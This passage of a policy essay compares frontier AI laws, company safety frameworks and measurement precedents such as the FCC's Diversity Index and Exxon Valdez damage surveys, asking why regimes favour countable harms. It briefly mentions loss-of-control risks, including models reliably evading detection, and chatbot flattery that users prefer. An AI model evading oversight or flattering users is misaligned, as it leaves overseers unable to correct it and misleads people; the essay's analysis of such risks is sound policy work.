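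The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It does not treat a fall in share value as property damage, so a rumour spread by AI that cut a company's market value by billions would not count on that basis.

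Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first such mandate. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will check each year from 2028 whether a developer complies with the requirements on frameworks and transparency. They can therefore find that a company manages catastrophic risk badly, but they have no mandate to examine other risks.

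One provision of New York's law might cover more than catastrophic risks, because it lets the state penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to test for manipulation, the state might be able to penalise it for breaking that promise. The company could argue that the law defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so anything else in the document is voluntary. Whichever side won, a cautious lawyer would advise against making the promise.

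California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but the department is not instructed to review the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York, the new office that administers the law can recommend changes to any part of it from 2028.

### Company frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. Companies have more freedom than legislators to add a risk, because they don't have to define it for a court.

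In the first version of its framework, Meta (2025) included only outcomes that met four criteria. They had to be plausible, which required a causal pathway with at least one scenario that testers could simulate. They had to be catastrophic, and they had to be net new, meaning that nobody could cause them with existing tools at the same scale or cost. They also had to be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that the damage was felt at once or nobody could feasibly repair it.

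The word "or" keeps this last criterion from automatically excluding slow harms. If a generation grew up without learning to compare sources, few people might be left to teach the next one, and the loss would be hard to repair. A gradual loss of knowledge is more likely to fail the plausibility test, since no tester can simulate ten years of a country's public debate. It might also fail to be net new, because newspapers and schools have narrowed debates before.

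Meta limited that version to cybersecurity and to chemical and biological weapons. It was willing to act on these risks without a precise measurement. It conceded that evaluations could not yet definitively quantify how much a model would help an attacker, so senior staff would make the final judgement with advice from experts.

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third area. It also lowers the threshold for concern from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario to whether it would substantially contribute to one. Meta will add other possible catastrophes only after further research allows them to be "rigorously measured". Meta also promises to publish a document describing how it intends its models to behave, including honesty, and to report how well they follow it. This could expose some epistemic failings, but it is separate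 from the thresholds that can stop a release.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a related risk, after about 16 months. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons, autonomy and persuasion. A model was "high" risk for persuasion if its content could change beliefs as effectively as a person who sways a whole country. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion and tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

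The revised framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the level in the state laws. These criteria only partly explain why the framework omits persuasion from its tracked risks. OpenAI had been measuring persuasion, so measurability alone can't have been the problem, and a shift in public opinion has no death toll to compare with the threshold. Persuasion still has some safeguards, but a high score no longer triggers those the framework requires before release.

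Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI moved opinions on British policy proposals by about 13 points. That effect is substantial, but it would not meet the threshold by itself because the researchers identified no severe harm. The threshold therefore covers dangerous persuasion but, like the Code's definition of manipulation, leaves out ordinary use.

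Even for the risks they do cover, company frameworks have serious gaps. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in the other frameworks would reach only 52%. Most companies did not set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, say what capability would make them pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

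The last of these gaps matters most for epistemic harm, because a company that looks only for known dangers will find weapons and cyberattacks, which have long histories, before it finds a new way for public debate to narrow. Most companies also have not set numerical risk tolerances for the harms they do include, which weakens the claim that they leave out epistemic harms because they insist on numbers.

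### Guidance and testing without legal force

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, covers diffuse epistemic harm better than any of the laws. Its 2024 profile for generative AI names twelve risks. Several are familiar from other frameworks, such as weapons information, cybersecurity and abusive images. Others match the harms to knowledge closely:

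- **Confabulation** is the confident presentation of false content, as when a chatbot invents a court case.
- **Information integrity** concerns content that blurs fact with opinion or fiction, as well as large-scale disinformation.
- **Human-AI configuration** includes excessive reliance on a system and emotional attachment to it.
- **Harmful bias and homogenization** includes outputs so uniform that they lead to poor decisions.

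The profile has a heading that covers the sameness of the traffic papers, and it suggests actions a city could take to manage the problem. But the profile is voluntary, and its official support has weakened. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the institute remove references to misinformation from its risk management framework, which the profile accompanies.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has continued to study AI's effects on belief, and its researchers took part in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. But it has no regulations to enforce, so companies don't have to act on its findings.

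### Whether a slow harm could trigger a duty

The table's test case is a gradual narrowing of public debate through ordinary chatbot use, without deception or malicious users.

| Instrument | Status | Main threshold | Could the slow harm trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Applies since February 2025 | Manipulative or deceptive technique and significant harm | No |
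| EU AI Act, disclosure of AI-written text | Binding | Text on matters of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility | Only a duty to disclose; reviewed text is exempt |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 | Risk specific to the most advanced capabilities; presumption above 10^25 operations | Possibly, but hard to show that the risk is specific to them |
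| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published July 2025 | Four risks always assessed, others if the company finds them systemic | Yes, a duty to consider risks to democratic processes; further duties are unlikely |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | No |
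| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as California | No |
| Meta's framework, version 2 | Company policy | Catastrophic outcomes in three areas | No, unless Meta adds it after further research |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Company policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Company policy | Manipulation in high-stakes contexts with severe harm | No |
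| US standards institute's profile | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | None; names homogenization and over-reliance | No duty, but suggests actions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Research and testing body | Serious risks with security implications | No |

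## Why do AI regimes favour harms that can be counted, and are they right to?

The laws and company policies that might have covered the forty traffic papers mostly depend on figures, such as 50 deaths, $1 billion or 10^25 operations. The fact that nobody can count epistemic harm does not by itself explain why their drafters leave it out. The EU's Code of Practice, California's law and several company frameworks all cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, even though no such catastrophe has happened and there is no record from which to calculate a rate.

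### Is counting the right description?

Multiplying probability by severity helps little when the probability is close to zero and the damage is almost unlimited. Analysts came to call these "zero-infinity" risks, as Amodio recounts in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025). Suppose losing control of an AI system would kill a billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of this means 1,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-thousand chance means a million. Experts who disagree by that much have no data to settle which probability is right.

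Developers rarely calculate the risk in public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that company frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike those used in aviation or nuclear power. Aviation authorities expect a manufacturer to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The numbers in AI frameworks are usually test scores. For instance, xAI and the start-up Magic set thresholds on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, states that the company estimates the probability of harm from loss of control, but its published tiers for that risk contain no probabilities. They describe what a model can do, such as reliably evading detection.

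These regimes therefore put numbers on damage and test results, but seldom on likelihood. More precisely, they favour harms that a developer can test for on a single model and that would end in one severe event. OpenAI's April 2025 changes to its own framework show that both conditions matter.

| Risk | Testable on one model? | One severe event? | OpenAI's decision in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
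| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Tracked, with safeguards required before release above a threshold |
| Nuclear weapons | Only partly, because much of the knowledge is classified | Yes | Moved to a list for further research |
| Persuasion | Yes | Not usually | Removed |
| Narrowing of public debate | Not directly | No | Not listed |

Nuclear weapons met the severity condition but not fully the testing one, while persuasion could be tested but did not fully meet the severity condition, and neither remained a tracked category. AI's ability to improve itself is an awkward case, because faster research is not in itself a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks this ability on the grounds that it could bring new dangers faster than the company could detect them, and perhaps irreversibly. The company can also test for it, for example by comparing a model's contribution with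 that of a mid-career research engineer.

Harmful manipulation is the least countable of the harms that the Code of Practice obliges its signatories to assess. The 2026 OpenAI document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. So a harm that is hard to test for can enter the rules and still have little effect on whether a company releases a model.

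### Where the preference comes from

European lawmakers based the AI Act on their framework for products such as machinery and toys, under which a manufacturer assesses a product before selling it. This works for a factory press, because a guard over the moving parts makes the machine safer in every factory that buys it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, identifies a gap in this approach to AI. The developer of a model has duties concerning systemic risk, while a product built on that model usually has to meet only transparency rules unless it belongs to a high-risk category. But convergence depends on how many people use the products and what they use them for. Testing a single model would not reveal that forty cities had consulted it about the same problem. Product-safety law can't be the whole explanation, however, because California's law owes little to it and excludes slow harms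 more firmly than the AI Act does.

Officials also need rules that they can defend in court. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) draws on the sociologist Max Weber to argue that bureaucracies depend on clear categories, even when a technology is changing too fast to have any. A judge can check whether a developer used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) points out that American courts are also more comfortable with harm that has already happened than with the risk of it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses sue for damages, but not the 6,332 whose misleading files had stayed with the agency. A resident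 who never saw a question about housing would have even less chance of being allowed to sue. The need to defend rules in court explains why drafters prefer sharp thresholds, but it is a weaker explanation of which harms they choose, since courts routinely apply vague standards such as "significant harm".

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, attributes official reliance on numbers to distrust. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (Porter 2007) traces modern cost–benefit analysis to public agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans dams and waterways and where engineers practised it before economists did. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone. By about 1940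 utilities and railroads were disputing them, and the Corps was soon fighting the Department of Agriculture and the Bureau of Reclamation as well. Standard methods let it give public evidence that it chose projects fairly. In the interview *The Greatest Number* (Florin and Porter), Porter is asked whether such professions were simply borrowing the prestige of science, and replies that the methods grew up inside institutions.

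Porter's explanation fits the EU's computing threshold. The European Commission has to regulate some of the world's richest companies, and a fixed number of operations protects it from the charge that it singles out firms it dislikes. The explanation fits company frameworks less well. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a "holistic judgment", and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. The Corps standardised its figures under attack from opponents who had money and their own engineers. Few outsiders can check an AI developer's evidence that closely, so the developer has less need to commit to a number.

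Industry also helps decide what the rules cover. In finance, systemic risk means that one failure can bring down connected institutions. Carey argues that in the AI Act the term has become a stand-in for lawmakers' uncertainty about what general-purpose AI might do. The definition is partly circular, because it compares the most advanced models with one another. It doesn't specify which dangers a company must prevent, so that is left to companies and the voluntary Code. Carey expects developers to settle on risks they can quantify and model, and cites the draft of the Code that made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, a change the final version partly reversed. But assessing loss of control remained compulsory in that draft, which suggests that ease of testing mattered more than quantification.

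Amodio sees a similar danger in the technical standards that will supply much of the Act's detail. Industry leads the work on them and could present its own priorities as neutral requirements, which Amodio calls "epistemic capture". Companies do borrow from one another, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for tracking a risk. But industry doesn't always get its way. Three months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the Code made it compulsory to assess harmful manipulation.

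Legal protection of speech helps explain why the American laws are narrower than the European ones. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, holding that falsity alone does not remove a statement's protection under the Constitution's First Amendment. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material on free-speech grounds. A state legislator who wants an AI law to survive therefore has good reason to confine it to weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. European legal tradition gives governments more room to restrict speech, and the European Code covers the distortion of beliefs. But the First Amendment restrains governments, so it can't explain why a private company would drop persuasion from its own framework.

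Developers' commercial interests might explain why AI regimes favour harms that can be counted. Safeguards against weapons inconvenience few customers, while measures against flattery or uniform answers would change the product for everyone, and participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattering answers. Two OpenAI documents offer some support for this explanation. The one setting out the company's own priorities leaves out persuasion, while the one written to satisfy California's law and the European Code includes manipulation. However, OpenAI says it left persuasion out because it needs solutions "at a systemic or societal level", a reason many independent experts would accept. OpenAI has also voluntarily made a costly promise to halt development of any model that reaches its highest danger threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.

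Product-safety law and free-speech law explain differences between Europe and the United States, but not why company policies also favour harms that can be counted. Ease of testing and developers' interests better explain this, although the available evidence cannot distinguish between the two, because a company that disliked a duty could always say that the harm was hard to test for.

### What this approach leaves out

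Kaminski describes risk regulation as a legal transplant that brings habits from the fields where it developed. One is to assume that people will use a technology and look for ways to fix it, when it might be better not to use it at all. Another is to overlook what is hard to measure. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Numbers can also hide a policy choice. For example, American regulators used a factor of one hundred to apply the results of animal studies to human food, which looked like a scientific finding but was largely their own judgement.

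Kaminski associates several features of diffuse epistemic harm with risk regulation. Risk regulation deals with populations instead of individual victims, and lawmakers often turn to it when causes are tangled or damage takes years to appear. Lawsuits are less suited to such harms, because a person who has suffered one small part of a cumulative loss can seldom prove who caused it. Risk regulation excludes epistemic harm because it habitually relies on measurement, though Kaminski notes that some risk regulation is qualitative.

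The AI Act regulates some harms that nobody has measured. Its drafters wanted to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, but had no test for which uses of AI threaten those rights too much. Lawmakers therefore negotiated a list of high-risk uses, which includes recruitment, education and border control. The Commission may add a use if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Act sets out factors for judging this but does not specify how to weigh them.

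The risk classes are therefore political judgements expressed in technical terms. Standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights will make more of these judgements when they write the details, and few voters will notice. This is a weakness, but the list also shows that lawmakers can regulate an unquantified harm when enough of them think it matters. They have regulated software that rejects job applicants, where the victims can at least be identified, but not the narrowing of public debate.

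### The case for counting

The best reason to insist on countable harms is that doing so limits the power of officials. If officials may act only on a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they have to explain how that harm would happen, and a company, a court or a newspaper can look for flaws in the explanation. Officials who may act on "damage to public knowledge" are hard to prove wrong. Regulators who rely on trust can also become complacent. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, contrasts the open, quantitative American style of regulation with a closed, informal and paternalistic British one. It blames British complacency for much of the "mad cow" epidemic, during which the government did not even create a database of affected cattle and herds.

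Wide discretion is most dangerous when officials use it to judge beliefs. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "knowingly false information" about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years, and its courts have since jailed people for talking about the killing of civilians in Ukraine. A democracy would pass a law on epistemic harm with better intentions, but a later government would inherit it. Even well-meaning officials could do damage, because new ideas that turn out to be true often look wrong at first. When Marshall and Warren argued that bacteria caused ulcers, most of their profession disagreed, and an official responsible for protecting medical knowledge might well have treated them as a threat to it.

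Deaths also deserve priority because they are irreversible. A city that notices its debate has narrowed can commission a different paper the following year, but it cannot bring back the victims of an epidemic. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm as a way of giving the worst risks attention in proportion to their size.

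Acting on weak evidence also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work and those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. Early action is easier to justify for engineered pathogens, because waiting could lead to millions of deaths. The evidence on convergence and dependence consists largely of short experiments on individuals, so a rule written now could easily target the wrong thing.

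### How far the defence reaches

The argument about discretion is sound, but it doesn't describe how current regimes work. The rules let companies judge which models are too dangerous and which wider risks are systemic, so much of the discretion has moved from officials to managers whom voters can't remove. Using numbers doesn't automatically restrain anyone either. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the Corps of Engineers had to combine its calculations with respect for the customs of Congress. The Corps calculated more rigorously when rivals could challenge its figures, but an AI developer's rivals and regulators seldom have the data to do so.

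The argument about dissent is stronger. It should rule out any law that lets officials judge opinions, though not a simple duty to disclose AI drafting. But it leaves out the power of developers, who already choose which views their models treat as legitimate. If the law doesn't cover harms to public knowledge, they will go on choosing with little outside scrutiny.

Governments can give priority to preventing deaths and still address other harms. The specialists who test whether models can help with pathogens have different training from the researchers who survey what people know about public problems, so governments can fund the surveys without taking anyone away from the tests. OpenAI may be right that persuasion calls for societal solutions, but someone has to provide them, and the American state laws on frontier AI don't assign anyone that job.

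What regulators can count also depends on what somebody has decided to record. British officials could have counted infected herds but did not, which made the epidemic harder to control. Similarly, an evaluator could ask ten chatbots every month for remedies for traffic congestion and count the different remedies they offered. Sameness would then be testable, at least in what the models produce. But sameness would still not meet the requirement for one severe event, and better tests would not change that requirement because it is a judgement about which harms deserve attention.

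Favouring harms that can be counted is reasonable when the remedy is drastic. Blocking a model's release can cost a company a great deal and deprive many people of something useful, so regulators should need strong evidence of a severe outcome before they do it. Weaker evidence could justify asking a developer to publish how similar its models' answers are, which would be far less burdensome. But current rules for the most advanced models rarely offer such intermediate steps. Carey points out that the AI Act abandons its graded approach for general-purpose models, which either pose systemic risk or do not. The Act therefore has no lighter duty for a risk that a company judges not to be systemic.

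## What happened when regulators put numbers on harms of this kind?

An official measure of how similar chatbots' answers are would have precedents. Regulators in the United States and Germany have tried to measure a few media companies' influence over public opinion, and courts rejected important parts of both attempts. American officials have also used surveys to put a dollar value on damage to wild places that most people will never visit. None of these cases involved AI, but in each one officials had to defend a number for something hard to define against companies with a lot of money at stake.

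### The Diversity Index

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, limited for decades how many stations one company could own and stopped newspapers from buying stations in their own area. One purpose was viewpoint diversity, the availability of a wide range of information and political perspectives. In 2002 a federal appeals court sent two of the limits back to the FCC for better justification. The FCC responded in its *2002 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2003) with a formula, the Diversity Index.

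FCC economists adapted it from the Herfindahl-Hirschmann Index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. They square each company's percentage share and add up the squares. Ten companies with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, while five with 20% each score 5 × 20² = 2,000. When companies with shares *a* and *b* merge, the score rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab,

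so a merger adds most when both companies are already large.

Sources of news have no obvious market shares, so the FCC had to construct them. It used a survey in which the research company Nielsen asked 3,136 households where they had found local news in the past seven days. The FCC gave television a weight of 33.8%, radio 24.9%, daily newspapers 20.2%, the Internet 12.5% and weekly newspapers 8.6%. It then divided each medium's weight equally among the outlets in an area, whatever the size of their audiences. It argued that the number of outlets able to carry a neglected viewpoint was what mattered, because a small station could always expand its news. Counting news audiences would also have forced officials to decide which programmes were news, which the FCC expected to raise constitutional problems.

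The FCC worked through ten sample markets, including Altoona, a small city in Pennsylvania:

| Medium | Owners and their shares (%) | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Television (6 stations) | Four owners with 5.6 each, one with 11.3 | 253.7 |
| Radio (14 stations) | Seven owners, from 1.8 to 7.1 | 114.1 |
| Daily newspaper | One owner with 20.2 | 409.9 |
| Weekly newspaper | One owner with 8.6 | 73.2 |
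| Internet | Cable 2.3, telephone 10.2 | 109.5 |
| **Diversity Index** | | **960.4** |

If two owners with one television station each merged, the index would rise by 2 × 5.633 × 5.633 = 63.5 points, to 1,024. If the daily newspaper bought one of those stations instead, the index would rise by 2 × 20.25 × 5.633, or about 228 points. By this measure, the newspaper's purchase is more than three times as damaging, which seems reasonable for a city with only one daily paper.

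The FCC modeled such mergers in markets of every size and based its new rules on the results. The rules (FCC, 2003) barred companies from combining newspapers, television and radio in areas with three or fewer television stations. They allowed some combinations in areas with four to eight stations and any combination in areas with nine or more, within the separate limits on television and radio.

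### Why the court rejected it

The rules never took effect. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit accepted the formula as a starting point but found, with one judge dissenting, that the FCC had applied it irrationally.

The court first objected to the weights. The FCC had left out cable television because few cable channels carried independent local news, yet it counted the Internet, where most local news came from the websites of newspapers and television stations already in the index. Taking the Internet out of the Altoona calculation and scaling up the other weights raises the index from 960 to about 1,111, a change more than twice as large as the effect of the television merger.

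The FCC's most embarrassing result came from giving every outlet within a medium an equal share. In New York, a television station run by Dutchess Community College counted for 1.5% of the whole market, while the New York Times Company, with its newspaper and a radio station, counted for 1.4%. The judges also pointed out that the FCC had insisted that some media matter more than others, yet ignored such differences among outlets within each medium. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules* quotes the court's finding that the limits on television and radio ownership shared this "same essential flaw".

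The rules also did not follow from the scores. In areas with five television stations, a company could buy a newspaper, a television station and half the permitted radio stations, which raised the index by 393 points on average, but not a newspaper and two television stations, which raised it by only 376. The FCC had never asked the public to comment on the index, and the court thought that doing so might have exposed such faults earlier.

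*Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting* had accused the FCC's majority of "outcome-driven thinking". The inconsistent limits lend this some support, as does the weight given to the Internet, which made markets look more diverse. But some of the FCC's other choices, such as ignoring cable and all national news sources, made markets look less diverse, so the index was probably more careless than rigged. The dissenting judge would have let the FCC use the index and improve the survey at the next review. The court's majority replied that courts must judge an agency on the evidence it has.

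In December 2007 the FCC adopted a simpler rule that presumed certain combinations of newspapers and stations to be acceptable in the 20 largest markets. Ten years later it repealed the restrictions on combining newspapers with stations. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the repeal in 2021, although the FCC admitted that it had sparse data on one important effect, ownership by women and minorities. The FCC's general judgement survived in court where its precise index had failed, partly because judges can check arithmetic more easily than expertise. This makes numbers awkward for an agency but useful to the public, which would not otherwise have known that the rules ranked a college station above *The New York Times*.

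The index also measured ownership, on the assumption that separate owners produce different views. If every station and newspaper in Altoona began drafting its local news with the same chatbot, the index would stay at 960.

### Germany's audience-share cap

German law uses a more direct measure. Until 1996 it limited a company to two television channels. Since then a company has been able to run any number, as long as it does not gain "dominant power over opinion". The law presumes dominance when a company's channels attract 30% of all television viewing, or 25% if the company dominates a related market, such as the press, or if its influence across all media is equivalent to a 30% television share (Langenfeld 2006). A commission of experts known as KEK applies the test.

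The first serious case came in 2005, when the publisher Axel Springer agreed to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. DW's *German Media Board Rejects Springer's Takeover Plans* (2006) put the deal at €3.5 billion and the readership of Springer's main tabloid, *Bild*, at roughly 12 million. ProSiebenSat.1 had only about 22% of viewing, so KEK had to decide how much weight to give Springer's other media relative to television. It compared each medium with television on topicality, reach and power to sway an audience, and gave daily newspapers two-thirds of television's weight. Springer had about 26% of the daily newspaper market, which added 17 points. Its magazines, radio and websites added a few more. TNS Infratest, which the Bavarian media regulator hired to review the method, gives the total as more than 42%.

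Nobody had measured the two-thirds weight that KEK gave newspapers, but KEK's conclusion did not depend much on it. Springer had 22 points from television and about 3 from smaller media, so a newspaper weight of one-fifth would still have brought it to the 30% threshold. It was harder to say what 30% meant. Under KEK's method, all newspaper publishers together would add 67 points to television's 100, and other media would add more. Each medium KEK includes therefore makes the threshold easier to reach, although lawmakers had set it for television alone.

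KEK refused to approve the merger in January 2006. The competition authority also banned it, on separate legal grounds, and the companies abandoned it in early February (Bundesgerichtshof 2010, a ruling of Germany's highest civil court). Springer continued to challenge KEK's decision in court, and in 2012 a Bavarian court held that KEK had "overstepped the boundaries of its decision-making powers in several ways", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In January 2014 the Federal Administrative Court agreed that media law had allowed the takeover.

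The 2014 ruling mostly concerned when KEK may convert other media into television share at all. According to Mainz Media Forum's *Vielfaltsicherung am Ende?* (2014), the announcement of a debate on the ruling, a company must normally first have at least 20% of viewing after subtracting a bonus of up to five points that the law grants broadcasters for carrying regional programmes and giving airtime to independent producers. The bonus reduced ProSiebenSat.1's share from 22% to 17%, so its press power no longer counted.

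Few companies can now reach the floor. *MedienVielfaltsMonitor I/2014* (2014), a survey by the Bavarian regulator BLM, put the RTL group at 23.5% of viewing in the first half of 2014 and ProSiebenSat.1 at 18.4%. The full bonus would have lowered RTL's share to 18.5%. According to KEK, no large German television company reached the threshold for review in the years after the ruling. Medienanstalt MV, the regulator of a northern state, points out that KEK could not open an in-depth review even if Google or Facebook bought ProSiebenSat.1.

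Audience share is a sound measurement, since advertisers pay for it and want it to be accurate. But it covers only television, so a person who watches for twenty minutes a day and spends three hours online affects it only through the twenty minutes. A measure could instead include all media, as the Bavarian regulator's survey does by weighting each medium according to its importance for forming opinions. Television's weight was 36.9% in 2014, so ProSiebenSat.1's 18.4% of viewing became about 6.8% of total influence. A law could use that scale, but the 30% threshold would be much harder to reach, and parliaments would have to choose a new one without any evidence of the level at which influence becomes dangerous. KEK wrote in its *Jahresbericht 2018* (2018) that the power of online services over opinion was still hard to estimate.

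### Asking people what they would pay

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishermen could document lost catches, but it was harder to value the loss to people who minded the damage to Prince William Sound even though they would never visit it. Economists call this a loss of passive-use value and measure it with contingent valuation, a survey that describes a specific way of preventing damage and asks people whether they would pay for it.

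The state of Alaska commissioned such a survey from a team led by the economist Richard Carson. In 1991 interviewers visited 1,043 people across the United States, described the spill, and proposed escort ships that would prevent another like it over the next ten years. They asked whether the person would vote for the plan if it cost their household a stated amount in a one-off tax, and varied the amount between people. The median household was willing to pay about $31. Multiplying by roughly 91 million households gives

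$31 × 91 million ≈ $2.8 billion.

Exxon settled with the state and federal governments that year, so no court ruled on the survey. The company paid $900 million in civil damages and about $125 million in the criminal case.

Exxon had also paid economists to examine contingent valuation. In their best-known experiment, groups of people said what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 when the plan would save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The critics concluded that people were paying for the good feeling of supporting a cause, not for the number of birds saved. Defenders of the method noted that the questionnaire had also described all three numbers as about 2% of the bird population or less, which makes them sound alike. That explains part of the result, but answers that barely change when the number of birds grows a hundredfold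 are a poor basis for setting damages.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such surveys deserved any trust. In 1993 the panel answered that they could give a court a reliable starting point if researchers met demanding conditions. Among other things, they should:

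- interview a random sample of people, preferably face to face;
- ask how people would vote on a specific programme at a specific price;
- ask what people would pay to prevent future damage, which usually gives a lower figure than the compensation they would demand for it;
- describe the damage and the programme accurately, and remind people of their limited income and of similar places that remain unspoiled;
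- let people decline to answer, and ask the others for their reasons;
- show that the answers respond adequately to the scale of the damage.

Researchers can meet these conditions. Carson's team repeated the Alaska survey two years later and got similar answers. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a government-funded team told some households about a smaller set of injuries to wildlife and others about a larger set. The first group was willing to pay $136 per household and the second $153, which the team scaled up to a total of at least $17.2 billion for the larger set. The second figure is higher, which answers the objection about the birds, although nobody can say how much higher it should have been.

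Harm to public knowledge would be much harder to price in this way. An interviewer can show photographs of oiled seabirds, but could not accurately describe the loss in the forty cities until somebody had established how far debate had narrowed. The respondents would also be the people harmed. A resident who has never heard anyone ask why jobs are so far from housing has no reason to pay to have that question raised, so the survey might find a low value because the harm had already happened. Contingent valuation relies on the damage leaving people's judgement intact, which is true of oil spills but may not be true of a loss of knowledge.

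The economist Jerry Hausman, one of the critics in the Exxon dispute, also took part in the argument over the Diversity Index. He told the FCC, on behalf of a media company, that Nielsen's questions about what people would do if a medium disappeared were unreliable. The FCC agreed that answers to such questions are less useful than reports of actual behaviour, and said it had used only those reports.

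### Break-even analysis

In a break-even analysis, officials add up what a rule costs and ask how large the benefit would have to be to justify it, without pricing the benefit itself. The US Justice Department did this in 2010 for new standards on wheelchair access to toilets, because it could not price the humiliation that the standards would prevent. It calculated that one requirement would justify its cost if preventing that humiliation was worth about five cents per visit, and it judged that the real benefit was greater.

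Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a country wants to require AI systems to show the sources for their factual answers. Compliance costs companies €100 million a year, and 50 million people each ask 200 factual questions a year.

50 million people × 200 questions = 10 billion answers

€100 million ÷ 10 billion answers = €0.01 per answer

The rule is worth having if showing sources raises the value of the average answer by one cent. Suppose a mistake that the sources would have exposed costs the user €50, perhaps through a missed deadline or a wasted journey. The rule must then prevent two million such mistakes a year, or one for every 5,000 answers. That seems easy to achieve, given that the European Broadcasting Union's journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers they graded.

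It is harder if hardly anyone opens the sources. If users check them for 1% of answers, the two million mistakes must come from 100 million checked answers, or one in 50. The argument is now about how often people follow a link and what they find there. A trial could measure that, whereas nobody can settle the value of an informed public. The calculation also leaves out any time that users lose. One extra second per answer is about 2.8 million hours a year, which would add €50 million to the cost at €18 an hour.

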